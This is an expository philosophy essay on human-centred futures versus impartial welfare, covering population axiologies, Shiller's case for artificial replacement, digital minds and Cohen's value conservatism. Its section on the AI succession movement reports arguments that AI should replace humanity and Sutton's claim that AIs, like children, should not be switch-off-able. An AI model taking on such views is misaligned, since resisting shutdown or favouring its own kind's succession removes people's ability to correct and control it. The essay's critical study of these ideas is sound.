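# Preserving human-centred futures and impartial concern for future welfare

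## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Moral philosophers disagree about how much it matters that the future belongs to humans. Many people want a human-centred future, in which humans, their communities and recognisably human ways of life continue and hold a central place. Impartial concern gives equal weight to equal welfare, whoever has it and whenever they live, so it seems to favour a future of other beings if their lives would go better. Philosophers dispute whether the wish for a human-centred future or impartial concern should guide judgments about the long-term future, and whether people have to choose between them.

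The subject is young because, as Torres (2025) explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, almost no one in the West believed that humanity could go extinct until the nineteenth century. The doctrine of the Great Chain of Being held that no link in creation could go missing, and Christianity taught that the world would end quite differently. According to Torres, philosophers have systematically explored a range of views about extinction only since about 2015.

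### Two futures

We can compare two possible futures, each lasting 100 centuries. In the human future, 10 billion humans live in each century, each with a lifetime welfare of 80, on a scale where lives below 0 are not worth living. That makes 10^12 lives and a total welfare of 8 × 10^13. Successors are beings, biological or artificial, who come after humans and take their place or live beside them. In the successor future, the last humans freely choose to have no children, and 100 billion successors live in each century, each with a lifetime welfare of 90. That makes 10^13 lives and a total welfare of 9 × 10^14, a little over eleven times the human total.

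The figures are invented, since nobody can measure a lifetime's welfare this finely or know what a successor's life would be like. We also assume that the change violates no one's rights and leaves the last humans no worse off than they would have been with children. Real extinctions would probably be violent, and almost everyone thinks violence is bad, so a case that included it could not show whether anything else about the ending of humanity is bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group that gives priority to suffering, similarly imagines a world where everyone strongly prefers not to procreate and there are no frustrated preferences, violations of consent or lethal violence. In Torres's terms, these assumptions make Going Extinct (the process) harmless, so any remaining disagreement is about Being Extinct (the condition that follows).

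The example also assumes that the successors have welfare and that it counts as much as human welfare does. Mogensen (2023) reports in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many philosophers think sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is enough for a being's interests to matter in their own right. Many others think that moral status comes in degrees, a possibility the example sets aside.

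### Impartial concern and population axiology

Impartiality is relative to a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, on which an agent is impartial in some respect, with regard to some group, if the agent acts the same in that respect no matter which members of the group gain or lose. An official could therefore be impartial among all human beings and still give humanity's successors no weight. Impartial concern extends to everyone who has welfare. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than anyone else's.

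This forbids preferring the human future merely because the lives in it are human. It does not determine which future is better, since the two futures contain different individuals, and different numbers of them. Comparing them requires a population axiology, which is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of welfare. The successor future is therefore better by a wide margin. It would still be better if each successor had a welfare of only 9, because 10^13 lives at 9 come to 9 × 10^13, which exceeds the human total. Cases like this make people uneasy about the view. The same reasoning leads to what Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better.

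The average view compares welfare per life. On this view, the successors' future is also better, by 90 to 80. The average strictly includes everyone who ever lives, but the past is common to both futures and no plausible figure for it reverses the order. If the successors' welfare were only 9 per life, however, the human future would be better. The average view has its own problem, which Greaves describes in *Population axiology* (2017). Adding many people whose lives are good but below average can lower the average more than adding a few people whose lives are miserable, so the view sometimes implies that adding the miserable people is better.

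Intermediate theories do not help the case for the human future here. Variable value theories follow the total view for small populations and approach the average view for large ones, and the successor future has both higher total and higher average welfare. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount *c* from the welfare of each life before adding. The human future then scores 10^12 × (80 − *c*) and the successor future 10^13 × (90 − *c*). The successor future scores higher for every *c* below about 91. A critical level above that would imply that every life in both futures makes the world worse.

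Person-affecting views are an exception, because they hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The last humans fare equally well either way, and everyone born later exists in only one of the two futures. If existing is not better for a person than never existing, then neither the successor future nor the human future is better for anyone, so on these views neither is better.

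It would be a mistake to conclude that a future with nobody in it and a future with successors are equally good. Suppose the empty future were exactly as good as one with successors at welfare level 90, and also exactly as good as one with the same successors at level 10. The two successor futures would then be equally good, although everyone in one of them is far better off. Greaves credits this argument to John Broome. A defender can reply that futures with different people in them are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. But if one future held blissful successors and another held an entirely different set of successors in torment, the defender would have to call those incomparable too, and hardly anyone believes that.

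Suffering-focused views start from the idea that suffering demands a response in a way that a mere absence of pleasure does not. On the strictest of them, negative utilitarianism, the outcome with more suffering is worse. A net welfare figure of 80 or 90 doesn't show how much suffering a life contains, so suppose that each human life contains 100 units of good and 20 of suffering, and each successor's life 95 of good and 5 of suffering. The human future then contains 2 × 10^13 units of suffering and the successor future 5 × 10^13. On this view the successor future is worse, although each successor suffers only a quarter as much as each human, because there are ten times as many successors. Mogensen notes that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously in this form, though many accept some milder version of its central idea. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments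 on the weight of suffering* points out that a suffering-focused axiology can sit alongside other ethical principles, and so need not imply that extinction would be best all things considered.

The case for the successor future therefore depends on which axiology is right, and that is unlikely to be settled soon. Greaves describes a series of impossibility theorems, each showing that any population axiology must violate at least one of a set of principles that all seem compelling.

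### What the totals leave out

Final value is the value something has for its own sake, not for what it brings about. The calculations above all treat welfare as the only thing that has final value, as Greaves acknowledges. Writers on population axiology usually describe an outcome by who exists and how well their lives go, on the assumption that other values, such as desert or shared culture, can be held fixed. They can't be held fixed in the two-futures case, because every human language and way of life lasts another hundred centuries in one future and loses the last people who lived by it in the other. If a human community has final value, the human future contains something that isn't included in the figure of 8 × 10^13. We can't tell from the example how much it is worth, or whether it could make up a gap of 8.2 × 10^14.

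Even if we had settled how to rank the futures, we would not yet know what to do. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed. If adding good lives makes an outcome better, there is presumably some moral reason to add them, but Greaves points out that other reasons may easily override it. So the total view gives the last humans a pro tanto reason to make way for the successors, though they may still have no duty to do so. If human communities have final value, there is also a pro tanto reason to keep them going, but a large enough gain in welfare might outweigh it.

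Partiality means giving extra weight to those to whom one stands in a special relation. Most people would find it monstrous for parents to regard their child as just one among millions. A human who summed welfare as the total view does, but was partial to humans, would have to count each unit of human welfare more than eleven times for the human future to come out ahead. Sidgwick thought it evident that a rational being must aim at good generally. Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grants that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe, but asks whether that should dominate practical reasoning, given that each person has their own life to live. Someone who shares Nagel's doubt can be partial without multiplying human welfare, by agreeing that the successor future is better and still thinking that humans have good reason to want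 the human one.

Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons need an impartial justification. Partialists hold that some admirable partiality is basic. Impartialists either deny that such partiality is admirable or derive it from impartial principles, for instance by arguing that everyone does better under rules that let parents favour their own children. An impartialist who takes the second view could accept a good deal of loyalty to humanity if it did enough good overall.

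### Four kinds of change

"Human extinction" is an unhelpful phrase in this debate because it covers changes that the two sides judge very differently. Torres, writing in Salon (2023), uses "terminal extinction" for the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* and "final extinction" for its disappearance without successors. Two people can both say they oppose human extinction even though one wants to keep the species and the other would welcome its replacement by something better.

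They are most likely to agree about extinction with no successors. On the total view, it loses the whole 8 × 10^13 of the human future, or the still larger total of the successor future. Greaves and Ord observe that on the average view it matters relatively little whether humanity continues, other things being equal. A negative utilitarian can see extinction as a gain, though a smaller one than people often suppose, because animals would go on suffering after humans were gone.

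Replacement means ending humanity and creating successors whose lives go as well or better. The successor future is an example. Its fullest defence is the philosopher Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). Shiller rules out force and imagines a shift over generations, in which the last humans have their artificial progeny for company.

A gradual transformation need not have a last human generation. Each generation resembles its parents, but after enough generations the descendants are nothing like the people alive now. The change need not be an improvement. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, one line of human descendants has declined into the small, incurious Eloi by the year 802,701. Whether a transformation ends humanity or continues it depends on what "humanity" means, and Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many different ways.

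Finally, successors may live beside humans. If the world had room for both populations in the example, total welfare would reach 9.8 × 10^14, more than in either future alone, so the total view would rank this future highest. Adding the humans lowers average welfare from 90 to about 89, so the average view ranks a world of only successors higher, even when keeping the humans does not make the successors worse off. Living side by side also does not guarantee a human-centred future. Shiller allows that a token number of humans might remain in small communities for the sake of diversity, but people who want humanity to hold a central place want much more than that.

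### Conflicts of values and conflicts of verdicts

Two considerations have a conflict of values when they favour different outcomes in some possible case. The wish for a human-centred future and impartial concern conflict in this way over the two futures, at least when impartial concern takes the form of the total or the average view. Two considerations have a conflict of verdicts only when they recommend different acts in the cases people actually face.

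Theories can disagree deeply about why an outcome would be bad and still support the same choice. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) describes a choice between saving 100 million people from malaria, with virtual certainty, and averting a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone and prevent all future generations. The total view favours averting the war because the future is so large. A person-affecting view ignores those future generations, but it also favours averting the war. About seven billion people were alive in 2014, so a 10% chance of losing them all amounts to some 700 million expected deaths, seven times the toll from malaria.

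Much the same may be true of humanity's future. Preventing a catastrophe that would leave no one alive serves both those who want humans to continue and those who want as much welfare as possible. In the two-futures case, these aims conflict only if successors with excellent lives are possible, people could recognise that those lives were excellent, and humans would have to leave to make room. Shiller argues for the last of these premises on the grounds that land, energy and raw materials are scarce.

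The positions disagree about someone who accepts every figure in the example and still prefers the human future. Shiller regards attachment to one's own species as a source of bias, like favouritism towards one's own race or sex. Defenders of the preference think it responds to something real. Some point to the value of what already exists, which conservatives about value think we have reason to keep even when something better could replace it. Others point to humans' relation to humanity or to one another.

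People also disagree about what the preference is for. Someone who wants "us" to continue might mean the species, a set of values, or a chain of communities that each inherit from the one before, and a gradual transformation could preserve one of these and lose the others. Even people who agree that the successor future would be better can disagree about whether it would leave a moral remainder, something rightly regretted even after the best available outcome. They can also disagree about whether anyone needs to face the choice, which depends partly on how many successors could live on the resources that one human community uses.

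## The impartial case for a future without humans

Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, no one's good matters more than anyone else's unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other. So impartiality, as he understood it, does not require equal shares. If a dose of medicine would save one patient's life but only ease another's cough, an impartial doctor gives it to the first. Sidgwick extended impartial concern to every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He also thought that a population should grow until total happiness, rather than average happiness, was as great as possible, which makes him an early defender of the total view.

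The total view implies that humans should be replaced if some other kind of being can turn the same resources into more welfare. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources and each life uses one unit, with a welfare of 80 for a human and 81 for a successor. If humans get everything, total welfare is 80,000. An even split gives 80,500, and giving everything to successors gives 81,000. Each unit moved from humans to successors adds 1 to the total, so the best allocation has no humans in it, even though the successors' advantage is only 1.25%. Humans would keep a share only if they were useful to the successors or could live on something that successors had no use for.

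The argument requires no hostility to humans. A total utilitarian would recommend replacing the successors in their turn if something better came along.

### Shiller's argument

Shiller reaches the same conclusion without relying on the total view. Shiller first assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways they choose, including consciousness, happiness, creativity and the ability to form relationships. Shiller defends this assumption only briefly. If interactions between neurons control what we do, and engineers can reproduce what neurons do, then the right arrangement of artificial neurons would behave as we do. We credit other animals with experiences because they behave like us as a result of similar processes, and the same reasoning would apply to artificial creatures. Shiller accepts that whether they would really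 experience anything is debatable.

Shiller also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human defects. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy. As a result, people age and fall ill, want things they can't have, and treat one another cruelly. Artificial creatures could be healthy, wise and emotionally stable. This assumption is more optimistic than it looks, because designers who can choose a mind's temperament might choose one that suits their customers better than it suits the mind.

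The moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, even if this changes who will exist. The last clause deals with the nonidentity problem. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so many of the people who live with its results would never have existed without it. It is therefore hard to say that the policy made them better or worse off.

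Shiller supports this principle with another that is harder to deny. According to the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain, again even if our choice changes who will exist. Most people accept this about global warming. They might still reject the first principle, on the grounds that causing harm is worse than failing to help. Shiller replies that this distinction makes little sense when the options would create different people. If we pick the worse future, no particular person in it is worse off than they would have been otherwise. The objection to picking it must be that it contains less well-being than the alternative, and that is equally a reason to pick a better future. Shiller adds that most policies with large effects on the future do some good and some harm, so we could hardly adopt any of them if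 only the harm counted.

This reasoning has a gap because Shiller declines to say why it is wrong to harm future generations, and some explanations support the principle about harm but not the one about benefit. Perhaps ruining the climate is wrong because people born afterwards will have a right to a habitable planet, which we will have violated. A human child born into a decent world has no such complaint, and neither does the happier artificial child who might have existed instead, since that child never exists.

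The step from beneficence to replacement resembles the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents who can choose among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller includes artificial children in the choice and extends it to every later generation, so that the advantage keeps accumulating. According to the resulting Artificial Replacement Thesis, once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them. The argument compares how well off the next generations would be, not how large they would be, so a reader can't dismiss it by pointing to the repugnant conclusion.

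Shiller leaves open whether replacement is a duty, and grants that a right to reproductive autonomy may permit people to have human children anyway. Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". The Future Beneficence Principle applies only if the people alive at the time would lose little from the replacement. Shiller thinks anguish and loneliness among the last humans are avoidable. But if people have good reason to care whether humanity continues, its ending is a loss to them however comfortable they are. The argument therefore also depends on the claim, which Shiller accepts, that there is no weighty justification for wanting humans always to be around.

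Some critics will say that human imperfections give our lives depth and that achievements mean more when they are hard. Shiller agrees that obstacles can improve a life but thinks it very unlikely that evolution gave us just the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that financial stability will mean more to them later. A creature's designers can include any limits that are good for it.

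Shiller argues that starting from scratch is probably easier than improving human beings, because our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair and our traits depend on complicated interactions between genes and environment. Even perfected humans would need food and space for bodies of a certain size. This last point is the strongest, since better medicine would not remove those needs.

Shiller answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by arguing that humans differ from each other only within narrow limits. Designed creatures could vary much more, and if they needed less land, the rest of the Earth could return to nature. It may also be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. Shiller adds in a footnote that it is about equally plausible that we should replace all animal life, because wild animals suffer so much. That proposal is in tension with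 returning land to nature, and most people who care about diversity would see it as a reason to distrust the premises.

### How much welfare digital minds could have

Shiller does not estimate how much more efficient successors might be. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, examine the question in detail for digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware. They think engineers might build "super-beneficiaries", beings that are far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. The idea of such beings comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected to utilitarianism in 1974 by imagining "utility monsters" that gain more from every sacrifice than anyone else loses.

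Some of their reasons apply even to digital minds with no more capacity for happiness than we have. Digital minds can be copied quickly, so their population could grow until it ran out of hardware. They would also need few resources, since they don't eat, need housing or catch diseases. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of an energy budget that could sustain either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

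Digital minds could also think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than humans, and so fit many years of experience into one calendar year. Multiplying this by the other advantages would be a mistake. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take nearly twice as much hardware, at least up to speeds well beyond ours. Running one mind at double speed would therefore produce about as much experience as running two at normal speed on the same hardware. Speed still matters because an existing digital mind could use extra wealth to buy itself more subjective life, which even a person-affecting view counts as a benefit.

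Other reasons concern how good each life could be. Human pleasures fade with repetition and depend on appetites that are soon satisfied, because they evolved to motivate us, not to make us happy. Designers could remove these limits and might also create pleasures more intense than any a human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary argument that such pleasures are possible. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal or mating improves those chances nearly as much per second. Natural selection therefore favoured extreme pain more than extreme pleasure, and a designed mind could have pleasures as strong as our worst pains.

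These possibilities matter most if welfare consists of pleasure. If it consists of getting what one wants, a digital mind could have wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Many people will doubt that such a mind is doing well, and some preference theories exclude unreasonable desires. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could instead want love, knowledge and achievement, and find close equivalents in virtual worlds. It is harder to explain what superhumanly strong preferences would be. The standard way of representing an agent's preferences assigns numbers that can all be multiplied by any positive constant and remain equally valid, so it gives no common scale for comparing two agents.

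On objective-list theories, a life goes well to the extent that it contains certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, whatever the person's attitude to them. Digital minds might have more of these goods than we do, too, with deeper understanding and more numerous, longer friendships. They could also differ from us in size, and it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most welfare for the resources they use. If welfare rises more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the most efficient population consists of many tiny minds, and if it rises faster, a few enormous ones.

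The claim about pleasures beyond human reach is speculative, but the claim about living costs is much less so, provided that digital minds can have welfare. The claim about living costs also matters on almost any theory of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at least one route would probably work once technology is mature.

But the same techniques could produce suffering as efficiently as happiness. Shulman and Bostrom also describe an economy in which competition drives the wages of digital minds down to what it costs to run them, and owners constantly erase old minds to make room for more productive ones. The argument for replacing humans works only if their successors have good lives, which a market would not guarantee.

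### Claims on humans who are not utilitarians

A simple utilitarian would give all resources to super-beneficiaries once they existed, and let humanity die out if humans were no longer useful. Many other moral theories forbid taking people's property for this, and treat giving away one's own property as generous but optional. Shulman and Bostrom accept this, but argue that ordinary principles of fairness could still cause problems for humans.

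The main example is a basic income, which governments might introduce if machines put most people out of work. Suppose digital minds have the same moral status as humans and an equal right to the payment. Because they can multiply quickly, an equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. Paying according to benefit would be no better for humans, since the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. If each digital mind also had a vote, they would form an overwhelming majority and could change the rules on property and tax. To prevent these outcomes, society would have to favour humans over beings with at least equal status and greater need, or limit how fast digital minds reproduce, which would violate reproductive freedom if imposed on humans.

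This problem arises after super-beneficiaries exist, so someone could treat it as a reason not to create them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar takes this approach to beings that surpass us in status and capacity for well-being. A person-affecting view supports the same policy, because on that view we have a duty not to harm existing people but no duty to create happy beings. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, for the nonidentity reasons that Shiller discusses. They think weaker versions, which give some extra weight to existing people, are more attractive.

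Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion is much more modest than Shiller's. Humans might owe a great deal to digital minds that already existed, but it does not follow that we should create them. Shulman and Bostrom favour dividing resources so that both humans and digital minds do well.

### Which population axiologies favour replacement

Mogensen surveys what different theories of value imply about human extinction. The survey does not cover replacement, but we can apply the same theories to the two futures introduced earlier (10^12 human lives at a welfare of 80, and 10^13 successor lives at 90) and to a third future with nobody in it.

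| Theory | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Total view | Successors, humans, nobody |
| Critical-level theory with a critical level of 10 | Successors, humans, nobody |
| Prioritarianism | Successors, humans, nobody |
| Average view, if the average so far is below 80 | Successors, humans, nobody |
| Procreation asymmetry | None is better than another |
| Equality alone, if we add up every inequality | Nobody, humans, successors |
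| Negative utilitarianism | Nobody, humans, successors |

Prioritarianism gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. We can represent it by converting each person's welfare *w* into a moral value *f*(*w*) that rises more slowly as *w* increases, and then adding up those values. If *f*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*w*/50), for instance, a life at 50 adds 0.63 and a life at −50 subtracts 1.72. A future of successors still has a much higher total than a human one when all the successors' lives are good. But a successor at −50 subtracts about 2.7 times as much value as one at 50 adds, so a prioritarian should worry more than a total utilitarian about mistakes in designing successors.

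On critical-level theories, the verdict depends on how welfare is divided among lives. Mogensen discusses Hanson's forecast of an economy run by emulations, minds copied from human brains, where copies that last only minutes or hours do most of the work. Suppose the successors' total welfare of 9 × 10^14 were spread over 10^16 such lives, at 0.09 each. The total view would rank this future as before. With a critical level of 10, each life would count as −9.91 and the whole future as about −10^17, far worse than having nobody at all. Digital minds are attractive on the total view because they are easy to copy, but that same ease could make them disastrous on critical-level theories.

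The average view favoured the human future when each successor had a welfare of only 9, but that comparison left out animals. Mogensen reports an argument by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas that wild animals make up most of those who have ever lived, and that their average welfare may well be negative. When the existing population is that large, the average view ranks futures by the number of new lives multiplied by how far each one exceeds the existing average. If that average is 0, the total is 9 × 10^13 for the successors at 9 and 8 × 10^13 for the humans, so the successor future ranks higher. If the average is below 0, adding lives that are not worth living can count as an improvement, which most population ethicists find very hard to believe.

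A version of the total view that separates higher from lower goods could reverse the view's usual conclusion. Mogensen describes a proposal that divides a person's welfare into higher goods, something like John Stuart Mill's higher pleasures, and lower ones. Any difference in total higher goods takes priority over any difference in lower goods. If human lives contained some higher goods and the successors had only intense bodily pleasure, the human future would be better no matter how many successors there were. This would defeat an argument based on raw pleasure alone, but not one based on superhuman knowledge and friendship.

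The procreation asymmetry is the view that adding miserable lives makes the world worse, while adding happy ones makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen argues that this view need not favour extinction. Critics often say that it does, since some future lives are bound to be miserable and the happy ones count for nothing. If a world contains one person at welfare level 5, adding a second person at 1 does not make it worse. A world with both people at 4 is better than the resulting world, because it is equal and has a higher total. So it can't be worse than the original world, which means that adding a happy person has offset the first person's loss of one unit of welfare.

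By similar reasoning, the world with two people at 4 is not better than the original either. So if the last humans gave up a little welfare to create happy successors, the result would be neither better nor worse than dying out without successors. Mogensen finds the same mistaken step in David Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm. If it were sound, that argument would favour a future with nobody in it.

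The theories that favour an empty future also have unexpected results. If successors never suffered and took over the land where wild animals now live, as in Shiller's footnote, a negative utilitarian should prefer them to an Earth left to those animals.

Which future is more equal depends on how we measure equality. Suppose 10^11 people have lived so far, each with a welfare of 50. Each pair of a past person and a future human adds a gap of 30, and each pair of a past person and a successor adds a gap of 40. The gaps total 3 × 10^24 for the human future and 4 × 10^25 for the successors, so on this measure it would be best if nobody else were born. Gustaf Arrhenius suggests that we should also count equal pairs as good. The successors are all equal to one another and form about 5 × 10^25 such pairs, against 5 × 10^23 for the humans, which could easily change the result. Most egalitarians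 also care about welfare, so few of them would choose between the futures on either calculation alone.

Perfectionists value excellence in fields such as art and science. In Thomas Hurka's version, the good is the full development of capacities central to human nature. Mogensen thinks it plausible that we should average excellence across people instead of adding it up. If so, a comfortable but mediocre future could be worse than a short and brilliant history. Tireless digital scientists might raise the average, but a theory about human nature offers no obvious way to compare their excellence with ours, and Mogensen treats the comparison between species as unsolved.

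### If the successors have no welfare

If nothing can go well or badly for the successors, their future has a total welfare of 0. On the total view, choosing it over the human future loses the whole 8 × 10^13, just as extinction without successors would. The total would still be 0 if the machines built a thriving civilisation and discovered more than we ever could. The result would be worse still if the successors could suffer and did.

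If *p* is the probability that the successors have the welfare we supposed, and they otherwise have none, their expected total is *p* × 9 × 10^14. This exceeds the human total whenever *p* is above about 0.09. A total utilitarian who maximises expected welfare would therefore choose the successors even if there were a 90% chance that they felt nothing. Some philosophers reject expected value as a guide to such gambles, and they could reasonably require a higher probability before choosing the successors.

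Even someone who maximises expected welfare should usually investigate whether the successors would have welfare before replacing humans. Suppose the probability that they would is 10% and a century of research would settle the question. Replacing humans immediately has an expected total welfare of 9 × 10^13. If humans wait a century and make way only if the successors turn out to have welfare, the expected total is about 1.6 × 10^14. Waiting is better because the delay would lose less than 1% of the successors' welfare, while replacing humans with successors that have none would lose all future welfare. Investigating doesn't help if we can never know whether a machine has welfare. Shiller calls that position very reasonable but points out that it leaves the moral question open, since better theories of the mind might one day remove the doubt.

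People could also agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the successors have welfare. Mogensen notes that some philosophers think consciousness matters even without pleasant or unpleasant feelings, and that others think preferences could matter without consciousness. On the second view, machines that feel nothing might still have lives that go well. Shulman and Bostrom think it is clear that digital minds could have preferences.

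### The movement for AI succession

Succession by AI now has open advocates outside academic philosophy. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium held in New York in September 2025 on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Some attendees hoped to enhance human beings or merge them with machines rather than end humanity, but a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that it would be acceptable if no humans survived, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit.

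The organiser, Daniel Faggella, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences of bliss and kinds of moral value that we can't imagine, Faggella thinks we should let it. This argument is close to Shiller's, since both depend on the successors being conscious and having something good in their lives. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has a series of interviews about which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. Larry Page, a founder of Google, also thought we should let digital minds take over, and in 2015 accused Elon Musk of speciesism for disagreeing.

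Other advocates hardly mention welfare. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism in 2022, describes it as faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe in *The future of AI*, and urges people to embrace it with courage and pride. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an essay in which Sutton compares AIs to children, says nobody would want to be able to switch off a child for doing the wrong thing, and denies that human DNA is sacred.

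In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson uses "descendant" in a general Darwinian sense to mean anything that a thing causes to exist and that shares its features and its tendency to spread. A novel counts as a descendant of its author if it influences other novelists. AIs are absorbing nearly everything in human culture that they can, so Hanson regards them as our descendants and thinks they deserve the indulgence that evolved creatures usually show their young.

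These arguments and the welfare argument can support different successors. If our successors were brilliant and spread across the galaxy but had no welfare, Shiller's reasons for replacement would no longer apply. Verdon's still would, and so would Hanson's, as far as they go, because such machines could be highly intelligent and inherit a great deal from us. If our successors were instead blissfully happy but no cleverer than we are and unlikely to spread, the welfare argument would favour them, but an argument from the growth of intelligence would not.

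Arguments from evolution or inevitability also need the premise that what the universe tends to produce is good, which their advocates rarely defend. The brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and nobody thinks we should welcome this because it is the next step. Hanson's argument is stronger, since many people think parents have special reasons to care about their children. But parents seldom think they should die to make room for their children, and it is doubtful that children matter to their parents because of resemblance and influence.

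Some critics focus on why these ideas attract people who build AI. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that such people feel a tension between their work and its dangers, and that ideas spread among them if those ideas cast them as heroes and promise a good future. Kulveit may be right, and this is a reason for caution when an AI developer finds the case for succession convincing. The explanation applies less well to Shiller, who published the argument in a bioethics journal in 2017, and it gives no reason to think that any of the premises is false.

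## The case for preserving valuable things that already exist

Faggella compares humanity to a torch that matters only for the consciousness it carries. On this view, a successor that carried consciousness further would be better. The philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected this attitude to anything valuable, and in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) he defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. This conservatism about value covers paintings, friendships and colleges as well as people. If it is right, replacing humanity could be a mistake even if the successor future contained more value.

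Cohen was a socialist and had little sympathy with political conservatism. According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's writings, Cohen wrote the paper in response to a proposal that All Souls, his Oxford college, accept outside funding. It was the last philosophical work he finished before he died in 2009.

### Value and its bearers

A bearer of value is the particular thing, person or community that is valuable, as distinct from the amount of value it has. Two equally beautiful paintings are different bearers of the same amount of value, so someone who cares only about amounts will see no loss if one replaces the other. Cohen thinks this attitude treats a painting as a mere vessel for beauty. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008), a blog post about a workshop where Cohen discussed these ideas, includes his example of someone who happily swaps a Tintoretto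 for a slightly better Picasso. That person never cherished the Tintoretto, because nobody can decide to cherish something only until a better thing comes along, though they can decide to value it that way.

Suppose we have something worth 5 units of value. We could keep it and make something else worth 5, or destroy it to make something worth 10. Someone who cares only about the amount of value should be indifferent, since the total is 10 either way. A conservative prefers to keep the old thing and add to it, and would still do so if the replacement were worth 10.1. Cohen admits that conservatism therefore sometimes means giving up value.

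The bias has limits, which Bader's review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* (edited by Otsuka) expresses in a formula. We should replace an existing thing only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*), where *x* is its value, *y* is the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight it has because it already exists. For example, if the existing thing is worth 5 and its extra weight is 2, we should keep it unless the replacement is worth more than 7.

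Cohen's argument for the bias starts from the premise that things with final value are worth cherishing. To regard something as worth cherishing, we must think there is reason to regret its destruction as such. But people who care only about amounts of value have no such reason, because they should regret a thing's destruction only if nothing as good replaces it. Cohen concludes that we are right to favour valuable things that already exist.

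A reader of the blog post objected that people often give up cherished things for better ones, with great regret. The author replied that regret over hard choices can't explain why giving up something we have differs from passing up something we could have had. Someone might choose a well-paid job over one that would bring more friends, but giving up an existing friend for money is very different.

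A more serious objection is that the old thing may be worth more. Sass points out in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that history and rarity can add to a thing's final value. The pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be more valuable than a pen that writes better. So people who would rather keep a historic building than replace it with a more useful one may be maximising value. Stipulating that the new building is worth more doesn't remove the problem, because people may still count the old building's history in its favour. Sass nevertheless thinks conservatives may be right, because the strength of a reason could depend on the kind of value at stake as well as the amount.

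In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022), O'Brien agrees that Cohen's examples do not favour conservatism over ordinary theories of value, and offers a better test. In one possible history, a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In another, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. Neither history contains more of the thing, but only the first contains its destruction. If you prefer the second, you seem to share Cohen's attitude. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), Quigley accepts that the case isolates a conservative intuition but doubts that anything so abstract explains why people are so loyal to what they have.

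### Cohen's three grounds

Cohen gives three grounds for the conservative attitude: particular value, personal value and accepting the given. His paper concentrates on the first. We respond to a thing's particular value when we value it as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the value in it. Personal value comes from a thing's special relation to someone. For example, Cohen had a favourite pencil eraser that he did not think was especially valuable. Accepting the given means recognising that we can't, and shouldn't, shape everything to our own aims.

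Cohen calls an attitude of universal mastery repugnant, and at its extreme insane, but sets the subject aside as too deep for the paper. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism* (2019), regards acceptance of the given as the basis of Cohen's other two grounds. Quigley gives a more practical reason, that people who are always looking for improvements, even if they usually find them, may be less happy than people who are content with what they have.

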